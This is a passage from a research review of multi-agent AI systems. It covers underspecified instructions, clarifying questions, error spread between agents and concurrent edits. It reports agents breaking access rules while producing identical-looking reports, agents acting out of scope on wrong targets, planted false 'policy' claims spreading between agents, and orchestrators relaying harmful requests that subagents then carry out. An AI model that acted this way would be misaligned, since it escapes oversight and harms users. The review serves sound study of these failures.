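| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% |
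| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the versions with an ambiguous goal and those with a missing one. Some agents sensibly stopped to ask a question, but nobody answered, and their runs usually counted as incomplete. However, of 141 missing-goal runs of the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness that were examined more closely, 112 complied without finishing, and the agent had asked a question in only 55 of those.

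Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points. It also added the most tokens of any kind of gap, about 67,000 per run, which the agents probably used to find and compare possible sources.

Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so the work usually looked finished even though the agent had broken a limit. Huang and colleagues compared twelve runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro on one task, a report on access logs, with six runs fully specified and six given ambiguous constraints. The agent broke an access rule in five of the twelve runs, but all twelve reports were byte-identical, so an orchestrator that checked only the report could not have identified those five runs.

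The 73-point drop partly reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks. In the missing-constraint version of the scheduling task, the request omits the prohibition and encourages the agent to use the prohibited material. The agent could not have known this was wrong, so a success rate of zero is not evidence of carelessness. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still warns against secret material. Agents broke the constraints in 53% of those runs, though some tool descriptions made the restricted material sound useful.

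### Is a missing detail worse than a vague one?

In AM-Bench, missing details lowered success more than ambiguous ones did, by 12.5 points for goals, 8.4 for context and 33.7 for constraints. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found the opposite when they removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. In a trial on simulated office work, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks within three attempts when they deleted a detail, and 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They argue that a vague phrase often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas an obvious gap may make it notice that something is missing.

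The AM-Bench results give this explanation some support. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal and in 13.2% with an ambiguous one. Since nobody replied, the benchmark penalised missing goals, which agents were more likely to notice.

The repeated runs also hint at whether copies of an agent would fail together. When the same model ran the same task three times with an ambiguous goal, some runs succeeded and others failed in 29% of cases, compared with 18% when the task was fully specified. When constraints were missing, every run failed. Comparing several subagents' results might therefore expose a vague goal, but it is much less likely to expose a constraint that every brief left out.

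### Differences between models and harnesses

Success on complete instructions did not predict success on incomplete ones. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on fully specified tasks, but they came fourth and fifth when success rates were averaged across the six versions with gaps. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on those versions, at 24.8%.

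The harness affected how often agents asked. Across the six versions, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses. No harness was best for every model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A developer who gives subagents a cheaper model than the orchestrator's would need to test that model in the same harness, because the orchestrator's results may not carry over.

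### Acting on the wrong target

AM-Bench counts broken constraints but doesn't distinguish acting on the wrong object from going too far. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues built from tasks in running and updating software, makes that distinction. They varied how clearly the request stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether it suggested a contained or a shared setting (two levels). Applying every combination to 69 kinds of task gave 2,208 requests.

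A run had a *wrong target* if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and was *out of scope* if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. A run could have both errors. Depending on the model and harness, agents made at least one of these errors in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted.

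| Request | Correct and within scope | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated exactly | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |

Leaving the target vague did much more harm than leaving the action vague. An agent can often work out what to do when only one object fits the request, but when several fit, the agents tended to pick a plausible one and act on it.

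An unclear target counts as a context gap in AM-Bench, where agents with context gaps complied in more than 91% of runs. The contrast with UnderSpecBench probably comes from the type of work. Many AM-Bench tasks end in a report or a new file, where using the wrong source makes the result wrong but changes little else. Many UnderSpecBench tasks involve deleting, restarting or reconfiguring something that already exists. A context gap therefore looks much more dangerous for a subagent that changes things than for one that only reads.

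Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because the obvious question was which target was meant. Making the action vaguer had a less consistent effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clear and 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, but only 49.6% at the fourth. DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% of its runs.

How often the model asked also depended on the harness. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gave the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this.

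### What would answers have changed?

Huang and colleagues never answered their agents' questions, but they did estimate what answers could have achieved. They left the result unchanged for each run in which the agent hadn't asked anything. For each run in which it had asked, they substituted the average result of the three fully specified runs with the same task, model and harness:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

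Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the three matching runs.

By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, more than the 31.6% for ambiguous goals. The gains would have been 6.6 points for ambiguous context and 9.6 for missing context. For constraints, they would have been only about 3 points, and average compliance would still have been 30.1%.

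Asking would have helped with missing constraints. When agents asked, the estimated success rate rose from zero to 64.8%. But they asked in only 4.9% of the runs with a missing constraint, so asking would lead to success in an estimated 3.2% of those runs. An agent can keep working without a prohibition and may never notice that it is missing, whereas a missing goal leaves it with no task and so gives it a reason to ask.

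The estimate is optimistic about what each question achieves. It assumes that one question would restore every missing detail, including those the agent didn't ask about, and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also leaves out tokens spent and limits broken before the question. But it assumes that agents keep their current habits, so it doesn't show what an agent could gain by asking more often.

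Pu and colleagues tested real exchanges by giving models a tool for questioning a simulated user that knew the removed details. The results below are for 285 task variants, averaged over the models tested. Each score is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Type of work | Full information | Details removed | Details removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
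| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Agents that could ask a user recovered more than half of the loss on the first benchmark, a third on code repair and about a fifth on office work. The losses are probably larger than ordinary requests would cause, because the researchers deliberately included many variants that agents had failed in earlier trials.

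Asking questions also helped far more with missing constraints in LHAW than in AM-Bench. On MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked a constraint, it raised success by 29 to 45 points, depending on the model. The word "constraint" covers different things in the two benchmarks, which partly explains the gap. In LHAW, a constraint is typically a threshold or a selection rule, such as what makes someone a "top" customer, so the agent can see that the term needs a definition. AM-Bench's constraints are mainly rules about what the agent may open or do, and their absence is much harder to notice.

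### When does an answer come too late?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the LHAW variants and supplied the missing detail partway through the agent's work. They measured time as a share of the actions the agent normally needed with full information.

On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 80% of tasks within three attempts when they had the goal from the start, and 40% when they never received it. Agents that received the goal after 10% of the work solved 78%. That fell to 50% when they received it after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, no better than never receiving it. These figures come from 18 combinations of task and model, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

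If the agent lacked a data source or another input, an answer after 10% of the work raised success from 33% to 46%. Answers at 30% and 50% raised it by only 3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal after 90% of the work still raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because agents can revise code more easily than they can recover from a wrong sequence of tool calls. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

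Agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask questions tended to ask late. In 100 office-work sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, but asking this late would be a serious problem with subagents. The three coding agents that Li and colleagues studied typically started their first subagent within roughly the first quarter of a run, so an orchestrator that first asked a question halfway through would usually have subagents already working.

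### When is a question worth its cost?

Decision theory has a standard rule for this. *Value of information* is the most a decision-maker would pay to learn something before acting, and *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) subtracts the cost of learning it to get the net value. For someone who cares only about average results, this becomes

net value of asking = expected result with the answer − expected result of the best guess − cost of asking

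and the agent should ask if the net value is positive.

Suppose an orchestrator is 70% sure what a request means, each agent that works on the wrong reading wastes $1, and interrupting the user costs $2 of their time. With one agent, the user's answer would save 30 cents on average, so guessing is better. With ten agents that all follow the orchestrator's reading, it would save $3, so asking is better even though the request is no vaguer. This assumes that each extra agent adds work rather than sharing a fixed amount. If a wrong reading could delete something worth $1,000, asking is better even with one agent.

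*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to language-model agents by comparing the expected gain from a question with the effort it requires from the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points on the paper's utility scale when questions required a lot of effort.

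The difficult part is estimating the probabilities. An agent that sees only one reading will calculate that a question has no value, however wrong the reading is. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, tried to train this ability directly. They gave a small model, the clarifier, the job of watching another agent and asking the user questions. During training, its reward for each question was

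R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

where P is the probability the model gives to the text of the user's true goal and L is the length of that text in tokens. The reward is positive if the answer made the true goal easier to predict. Not asking earns zero, so a question that only adds confusion scores worse than silence.

They tested the clarifier with five different agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, while asking 1.2 questions per task and adding only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

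The formula has no explicit penalty for taking up the user's time, and training requires knowing the true goal, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in practice. The clarifier also acts only after a tool call has returned a result, which is too late if the call deleted something or started ten subagents.

A check on proposed actions would avoid that problem. She and colleagues built one that examines each tool call before it runs. It searches the request and the agent's history for evidence that supports the choice of tool, the inputs and the agent's interpretation of the request. If it finds none, it can block the call and ask the user. On one safety benchmark, it missed 2.1% of actions that departed from the user's intent, while a model that simply judged each action missed 44.3%. On a benchmark of office tasks, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. In principle, the same check could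 examine a brief before the subagent starts.

### Asking before the fan-out

The main argument for asking early is that the orchestrator can put the same answer into every brief. If it doesn't ask, each subagent has to deal with the omission separately, and in products such as Claude Code and Kimi Code, ordinary subagents can't ask the user questions. Even if they could, ten subagents might each ask the same question, and the user might answer it differently as the work progressed.

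The drawback of asking first is that work that depends on the answer can't start until the user replies. If the user has gone to lunch, a ten-minute job takes an hour. The orchestrator can reduce the delay by starting the parts that don't depend on the answer, ideally those that only read data.

An agent that asks immediately can also ask needless questions, because it hasn't checked whether the files already contain the answers. The orchestrator could avoid some of these by searching briefly before it asks. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that this search should be short if the goal is unclear and can run a little longer if an input is missing.

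Extra questions soon bring diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was very busy, and in others that the user was sitting beside it and it shouldn't guess. Across 300 runs with the busy user, the agent asked 124 questions, and having a user to ask improved its average progress through its tasks by 16.7 points. With the original prompt, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With the user beside it, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added 2.3.

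Too many questions may also make users less attentive. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but someone who nearly always says yes is likely to read the next request less carefully.

All of these benchmarks test single agents, so applying their results to subagents is an inference. The Specification Gap experiment gave vague briefs to pairs of agents, but neither agent could ask questions. The inference seems fairly safe for a subagent that receives a brief and works alone, since it is in much the same position as a single agent with a vague request. It is weaker for the orchestrator, because dividing the work might reveal a gap that the orchestrator would have missed if it had done the work itself.

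The results for missing constraints are the most worrying when extended to concurrent subagents. Suppose a user forbids changes to customer records and the orchestrator omits this from ten briefs. Each subagent is then in AM-Bench's missing-constraint condition, where agents asked in 4.9% of runs. If the ten decided independently and had a way to ask, there would be a 61% chance that none of them did. With a missing goal, where agents asked in 31.8% of runs, the chance would be only 2%. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the real chance that none asks is probably higher in both cases. Waiting for subagents to ask is therefore a poor way to find a missing constraint. Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints before anything else, which also makes sense for an orchestrator writing a brief.

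## How far does one agent's mistake spread to the others?

If the orchestrator leaves a constraint out of ten briefs, all ten subagents lack it from the start. A mistake that only one subagent makes may stay in its part of the work, or it may spread to other agents that read that work and build on it.

Even a mistake that stays put can ruin the whole result. Suppose n subagents each write one part of a program without seeing the others' work. Each makes a serious error with probability p, and one error is enough to break the program. The probability of failure is

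1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten subagents each have a 5% chance of making an error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes an error is about 40%, eight times the rate for one subagent. A single agent that wrote all ten parts with the same error rate per part would fail just as often.

If a checker examines each part before the orchestrator combines them and catches 75% of the errors, the rate of surviving errors falls to 1.25% per part, and the probability of failure falls to 12%. To reduce the probability of failure to 5%, the checker would have to catch about 90% of the errors.

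### Shared blind spots

These figures hold only if errors are independent, both between subagents and between each subagent and the checker. Copies of one model can violate both conditions, and the two violations have opposite effects.

As with the ten readings of an ambiguous brief, failure is less likely when the subagents make the same errors, and its probability falls from 40% to 5% if they always err together. But a checker that shares those errors does harm, because it approves mistakes it would have made itself.

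In Beaumaster and Schrater's card game, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error rate of 11% for one copy and 9% for three together, which implies that a second copy shared at least 82% of the first one's mistakes. If a checker missed 82% of the subagents' errors and caught the rest, the probability of failure would fall only from 40% to 34%. This assumes that the subagents' own errors are independent of one another because they work on different parts.

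This example is pessimistic, because checking is often easier than doing the work, and a checker that can run the program doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. But a 75% catch rate measured on one set of errors may not hold for errors made by copies of the checker. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a limit on how far this kind of redundant approval can suppress mistakes, and the proof allows for correlated errors.

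### A model of how false claims spread

The formula also assumes that no agent builds on another's mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, drop this assumption and treat a false claim like an infection that agents catch by reading each other's output.

Their model follows one claim through rounds of messages. The matrix A records who reads whom: the entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it to each of its readers, and a probability δ of dropping it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

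s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β × a_ij × s_j(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it but adopted it from at least one of the agents it reads.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the *spectral radius* of the matrix, which is roughly the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows at each step. If each of four agents reads the other three, the routes triple at every step and ρ(A) is 3. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with three subagents that don't read each other, the routes triple on the way to the subagents but not on the way back, so they triple every two steps and ρ(A) is √3, or about 1.73.

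Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10 for four agents that shared one conversation in AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems. So βρ(A) is 0.78, well above δ, and the claim's reach should initially grow by a factor of about 1.68 per round. By the end, the claim had reached 76% of the agents on average.

The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's output. Every route ends at the last agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition can never be met. But an error can still spread easily down the chain, since each agent only has to pass it on once. The table gives the estimates from a calibration test with five agents, with βρ(A) calculated from the definition of A.

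| Who reads whom | β | δ | βρ(A) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central agent and four others read each other | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | Depends on the links | 82% |

The close match between the model's curves and the observed ones is weak evidence for the model, because each curve had only four points and the researchers could adjust two numbers to fit them. The agents also had no reason to reject what they were passing on, since it was a random codeword that was neither true nor false.

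### Where the mistake starts

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test in six multi-agent frameworks, with three or four agents each. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about where some data had moved in the first agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. Giving one agent the role of reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread.

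They also planted errors in different agents in CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks built around a central agent. An error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the system in both. An error planted in a worker had an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Most of the coding products described earlier also have an orchestrator at the centre, so a misreading by the orchestrator is likely to reach every subagent, while a misreading by one subagent has to get past the orchestrator first.

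The 100% figures probably overstate how often an ordinary mistake spreads. In other tests, the researchers put a false claim in a message instead of in an agent's standing instructions. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely affected the final result, although it did so 46.7% of the time in one combination of framework and task. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it affected at least 85% of the results in every framework except CrewAI. An agent's trust in the source seems to matter a great deal. A subagent has good reason to trust its brief, so a mistake in a brief may spread more like the claim presented as policy than like the one stated plainly.

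### Filtering claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the agents and breaks each message into single claims. It compares these with a record of confirmed claims, lets through those that agree, and returns those that conflict to the sender for correction. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the fastest mode lets it through with a warning label, the balanced mode checks it if it comes from an influential agent, and the strict mode always checks it.

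The next table shows results averaged over three frameworks and three wordings of the planted claim. A result is usable if it completes the task without containing the error.

| Method | Free of the error | Usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
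| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The fastest mode gives most of the benefit, and the strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens to gain five more points. Blocking false claims was essential, because when the filter only identified them, just 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no filter. The conflict reports in the Specification Gap experiment were similarly unhelpful to an agent that didn't know which version was right.

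The filter worked by slowing the spread. In the AutoGen group, it reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05, while the estimate of δ fell to zero. βρ(A) was then 0.15, still above δ, so the claim should have kept spreading. But it spread so slowly that it had reached only 17% of the agents in the fastest mode, and 8% in the strict mode, when the work ended. Whether βρ(A) exceeds δ is therefore a poor guide to how far an error spreads in a short job.

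A more basic limitation is that the filter can miss errors caused by vague instructions. It checks claims against earlier confirmed claims and a knowledge base that the researchers built. If a subagent takes "next Friday" to mean the wrong date but reports that day's meetings accurately, the filter would have no false claim to block.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

Planted errors help measure spread, but agents might handle each other's natural mistakes better. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 chains built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The agents answered factual questions in ten subject areas, and each agent after the first received the question and all earlier answers before writing its own.

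The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored the claims' lack of factual support from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In chains of three agents, the average score fell by 36%, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so the chains reduced unsupported content.

Factual accuracy, however, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed some true claims while cutting doubtful ones. The errors therefore shrank on only one of the two measures.

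These chains differed from Xie and colleagues' in two ways that probably helped. Nobody had given the mistakes any special authority, and every agent could see the original question, so it could work out the answer afresh. Many subagents can't do this because they don't see the user's request, which also leaves them nothing to compare the brief with. The orchestrator still has the request, so it is better placed to check the results when they come back.

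### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

Xie and colleagues use one value of β for a whole system, although some agents may pass on nearly every error while others correct most of them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately, using a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

REPA runs a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted. Another model, the observer, then compares the two runs. It scores how much each agent's input and output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the sources, and irrelevance. From many such pairs, REPA estimates two matrices for each agent:

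change in input = A × (inserted error and changes in the outputs the agent reads)

change in output = M × change in input

(Here A describes how strongly outside changes show up in an agent's input, and M describes how the agent responds. This A is not the matrix in Xie and colleagues' model.) REPA predicts the effect of a new error by taking the change measured where the error enters and carrying it through the agents in the order they run. For example, with one kind of error, suppose the first agent passes on 60% of a change and the second, which reads only the first agent's output, passes on half of what it receives. The final output should then change by 30% of the original amount.

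Yu and colleagues tested this on six ways of organising agents, using three Qwen models and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without modelling the agents in between. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the test conditions averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for the regression, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

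REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Its ranking correlation also varied widely across ten subject areas, from 0.50 to 0.93. It looks useful for finding the most fragile arrangement but not for estimating how often a system will fail, partly because the scores measure changes in content rather than the probability of failure.

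REPA can also help to find the agent at fault. The agent with the worst output may only have inherited an error from an earlier one, so REPA subtracts the part of the decline attributable to earlier agents. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA located the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent that had changed most. In a separate test, disabling agents lowered accuracy from the intact system's 32% to 17%, and restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised it to about 31%.

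Yu and colleagues inserted a factual error either into the input that all the agents shared or into one agent's input. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the error at one agent lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. This is the most relevant result for vague briefs, and it doesn't depend on REPA's predictions.

The largest of the three models was the most accurate before the error, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents received the error. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when every agent could read the others, but only from 34% to 28% in a system with rounds of feedback. This is a single comparison, so it doesn't show that feedback always limits the damage.

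### Google's comparison of five arrangements

Whether several agents make more errors overall than one is a separate question from how errors spread. Anthropic's comparison couldn't answer it because it didn't control for token use. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave every arrangement about the same total token budget.

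They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
- an orchestrator with subagents, which the study calls centralized;
- agents that debate as equals, which it calls decentralized;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between subagents.

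The multi-agent versions usually had three working agents. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the other arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
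| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain is a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Debate did best on web research (a 9.2% gain) and office tasks (a 5.6% gain). The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements was −0.3%, but the results vary so much that this average is not very informative.

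The run records help explain the two extremes. A financial question divides naturally, so one subagent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A team gave one agent the recipe and had another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team used up its budget on messages about a task with only a few steps.

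The orchestrator beat the independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the orchestrator comparing the subagents' results before combining them. The orchestrator also cut the rate of errors they classified as an agent ignoring something already established, from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%. The hybrid had more channels for messages, but its rate of coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the orchestrator alone.

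The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. The threshold is a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so a single agent now exceeds that rate on more tasks. If the threshold still holds, adding agents would help on fewer tasks than before.

The study has fairly serious limits, however. Each attempt had an average budget of 4,800 tokens, shared by three agents. That is little more than twice the order history in Anthropic's customer-support example, and real products allow far more. The two benchmarks on code and command-line work used only 20 tasks each, so a typical result could be off by about 20 percentage points. A statistical model based on the data correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but for three newer AI models it predicted the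 hybrid, which wasn't the best for any of them.

### What the 17.2-fold amplification measures

The study is often quoted for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. The independent agents cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, which already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average. Even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

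Kim and colleagues use two measures of amplification. *Task-level amplification* is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is the meaning most readers would expect. *Trace-level amplification* is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on tokens in the run records. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are both trace-level.

| Arrangement | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate ÷ single agent's |
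|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The paper reports task-level amplification of about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures in the last column, calculated from the paper's average success rates, are a little lower, at 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the rest. In both sets of figures, the change in actual failures is modest.

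The practical meaning of the 17.2 figure is unclear. Independent agents don't communicate, and the study's classification records no coordination failures for them. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so their total work can't have risen 17-fold. Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination. Success rates are a better guide for a developer deciding how to arrange agents.

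The study also measured factual errors, where the results for checking were more encouraging. Having agents check each other's work, or an orchestrator check it, reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while using independent agents increased them by 4.6%.

### Would a mixture of models help?

Every team in the main comparison used copies of one model, so the results reflect any blind spots those copies shared. A smaller test on BrowseComp-Plus used teams of mixed models. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher. Many of the mixtures included a much weaker model, which could explain the loss. But a team with two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator and GPT-5 as subagents, scored 20 points lower than its comparison team.

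The mixed teams may have shared fewer errors, which these scores don't measure, but any such benefit was too small to outweigh the drawbacks. Beaumaster and Schrater measured shared errors directly and found that mixing four Claude models reduced them only slightly.

Companies often save money by giving a strong orchestrator weaker subagents. In all three model families that Kim and colleagues tested, a weaker orchestrator with stronger subagents did better, though only by 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks. Similarly, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that delegating to a weaker subagent added errors in tests with forged records, while delegating to an equally strong one did not. If only the subagent reads the original material, a strong orchestrator may never see what the subagent missed.

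### Mistakes passed down as instructions

An error in a brief differs from an error in a report because the subagent receives it as an instruction. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Delegated Misalignment*, using 49 requests that a model should refuse. They gave each request to a single agent, and then to an orchestrator that could pass it to a subagent running the same model. The subagent saw only the orchestrator's instruction.

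| Model | Single agent complied fully | Orchestrator passed on the harmful intent | Subagent complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |

Delegation reduced full compliance for Claude and Kimi and raised it for the other four. The changes for Kimi and Gemini were only two requests each, so they could easily be due to chance. The changes for Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek were much larger.

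How far a mistake spreads seems to depend a lot on the orchestrator. Claude refused 59.2% of the harmful requests as a single agent and 71.4% as an orchestrator, so fewer reached a subagent. DeepSeek's refusal rate fell from 40.8% to 10.2%, and it usually passed requests on with their harmful intent intact.

Ying and colleagues attribute the increases to the structure of delegation, but their design allows other explanations. The orchestrator's instructions put it under pressure to complete the task, while the single agent had no such pressure. The last column also counts a subagent as complying fully if it carried out the instruction it received. The GPT-5 and Gemini orchestrators had usually removed the harmful part from that instruction, so some of the compliance may have been harmless. This second explanation matters less for DeepSeek, whose orchestrator passed on the harmful intent in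 65.3% of cases, more than twice the rate at which the single agent complied.

Vague instructions are a milder problem than harmful ones, and these percentages don't apply to them. But a subagent with a mistaken brief has the same difficulty. If an orchestrator turns "archive the old customer records" into "delete these 500 files", the subagent receives a clear instruction and can't tell that the user asked for something else.

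## What happens when agents change the same files or systems at once?

Agents that share files or a live system can spoil each other's work even when every instruction is clear and every agent reasons correctly, because the result depends on the order in which they read and write.

Suppose two agents work on `utils.py`, a file of functions that the rest of a program uses:

1. Agent A reads the file because it has to speed up one function.
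2. Agent B reads the same version because it has to fix a bug in another function.
3. B saves the file with the bug fixed.
4. A saves its own version, which has the faster function but still has the bug.

B's fix is gone, and neither agent receives an error. This is called a *lost update*. An editing tool that replaces a few lines instead of the whole file would prevent it here, but not if both agents changed the same lines.

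A *stale read* can do damage without any overwriting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give this example:

1. Agent A reads `utils.py`, finds a function named `f_A`, and starts writing `main.py`, which will call it.
2. While A is working, agent B renames the function `func_A` and saves `utils.py`.
3. A saves `main.py`, which still calls `f_A`.

The program now fails because `f_A` no longer exists. The agents wrote to different files, so a rule against two agents editing the same file wouldn't have helped.

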